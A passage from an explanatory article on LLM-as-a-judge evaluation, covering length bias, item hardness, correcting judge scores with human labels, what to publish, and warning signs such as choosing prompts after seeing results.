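A judge whose verdicts are nearly random gets a γ close to zero and has little influence on the ranking. In simulations, treating all judges as equally reliable gave intervals that became less trustworthy as the data grew. The model also produces intervals for the differences between systems. But each judge has a single γ for all pairs, so the model cannot represent a judge that favours a particular system.

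### When human labels are still necessary

Averaging over prompts removes only errors that differ between prompts. If a judge rewards length under every prompt, the average score will too. Kishore built this bias into the simulated ratings. For each standard deviation of extra length, the judges' scores rose 0.23 points more than the human scores. The averaged judge scores still correlated with the human scores at 0.88. If A's texts were one standard deviation longer than B's, the bias alone would give A a lead of 0.23, more than four times its lead in the example. An evaluator who has human scores can look for this bias by checking whether the difference between judge and human scores grows with length.

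Agreement scores also don't show which texts are hard to judge. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 small open judges with eight human raters on SummEval. It used a model related to item response theory to predict each rating from the summary's quality, the rater's severity and the criterion, and counted a rating task as hard if the actual ratings were far from the predictions. The judges' and human raters' estimates of quality correlated at 0.37, but their measures of hardness correlated at only 0.15. With just the three expert raters and the seven largest judges, Spearman's ρ was 0.69 for quality and 0.09 for hardness.

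Some of this mismatch is probably noise, since each human measure of hardness comes from at most eight ratings. The differences between criteria are more convincing because they average over 1,600 summaries. Checking whether a summary was consistent with its article was hard in 75% of cases for the LLM judges and 51% for the human raters. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. Human checks are therefore likely to be most useful for factual consistency. Cong and colleagues tried to predict which individual cases would be hard only for LLMs, but did only modestly better than chance. Choosing which criteria humans should check therefore seems more practical than choosing which texts.

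Human labels are necessary whenever the evaluator wants to claim that people would prefer one system, because the judge's scores alone cannot support that. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which corrects the judge with a small labelled sample, much as Guerdan and colleagues corrected persona ratings. In its simplest form,

corrected gap = judge's gap on all items + average of (human gap − judge's gap) on the labelled items

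Arawjo demonstrates this on synthetic data with a judge that favours long texts. The judge scored a plainer, shorter style of feedback 0.08 points lower than the original on a 25-point scale. After correction with human labels for 15 items in each style, the plainer style led by 1.43 points, close to the true 1.5. Agreement between the judge and the human labels looked excellent, at 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Arawjo considers the correction mandatory however high the agreement, because in the simulations the risk of a false finding on five-point ratings was often greatest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90.

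The labelled items must be a random sample, with human scores for every system on the same items. Arawjo advises at least 30 per system. A good judge makes those labels go further:

effective number of labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

where n is the number of labelled items, N is the total and ρ is the correlation between judge and human scores. With n = 30, N = 200 and ρ² = 0.4, the result is 45. If the human gap between A and B varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 1, its standard error is 1/√45 = 0.15, three times their lead. Thirty labels can therefore expose a large bias but cannot settle which of A and B is better. That would take roughly a thousand.

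When the judge only marks answers right or wrong, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects for two error rates instead. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The correction is

true share correct = (accepted share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 accepts 72% of a system's answers, the corrected figure is (0.72 − 0.3)/0.6 = 70%. The evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels, preferably for each system separately.

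### What to publish

Most papers leave out information readers need to tell whether a prompt affected the ranking. In Anand's audit of papers that compare systems with an LLM judge, 91% named the judge model, but only 39% gave its version and 20% stated whether they had repeated the evaluation. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a template for documenting LLM judges, also includes the date of access, which matters because providers update models without notice. *JudgeMoE* (2026) adds the rule for extracting scores and whether the scores come from the judge's written answers or from token probabilities.

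A full report of an evaluation like the one above would contain:

- the complete text of every prompt, including the rubric and scale, and how the evaluator checked that the prompts were equivalent
- the judge's exact version, the dates of the calls, the temperature and any reasoning setting
- the rule for extracting scores, and the number of refusals and unreadable answers
- the number of items, and the repeat agreement with caching switched off
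- every system's average score and the gap under each prompt, as well as the overall average
- an interval for each gap or rank, and whether it allows for the choice of items, prompts and judges
- the number of human labels, how the evaluator chose the items, and how well the human raters agreed with one another

The gap under each prompt is the most useful of these and takes no extra work to publish. Readers can use it to see whether the lead depends on one persona or output format, and to recalculate the average without a prompt they distrust.

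### Signs of trouble

Scores that bunch at the top of the scale can make a ranking look more stable than it is. If a judge gives nearly every text a 5, the gaps between systems' average scores will be close to zero under every prompt, and so will the standard deviation of those gaps across prompts. The results are similar only because the scale leaves no room for them to differ. The evaluator should look at the distribution of scores before the averages.

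Another warning sign is a table that combines new results with scores from an earlier paper, because the two sets may come from different judge prompts.

The hardest fault for outsiders to detect is choosing a prompt after seeing the ranking. If the gap between A and B is normally distributed across prompts, the largest of five gaps is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If A and B were equally good and the standard deviation were 0.045, picking the prompt most favourable to A would give it an average lead of 0.05. Messing made a similar calculation for developers who test 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena comparisons and publish only the best result. With one judge and one prompt, the expected gain was 56 Elo points. Averaging over five prompts reduced it to 46, and also averaging over three judges reduced it to 32. An evaluator can rule out choosing prompts after seeing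 the results by publishing the list of prompts and the plan for averaging them before collecting any scores.
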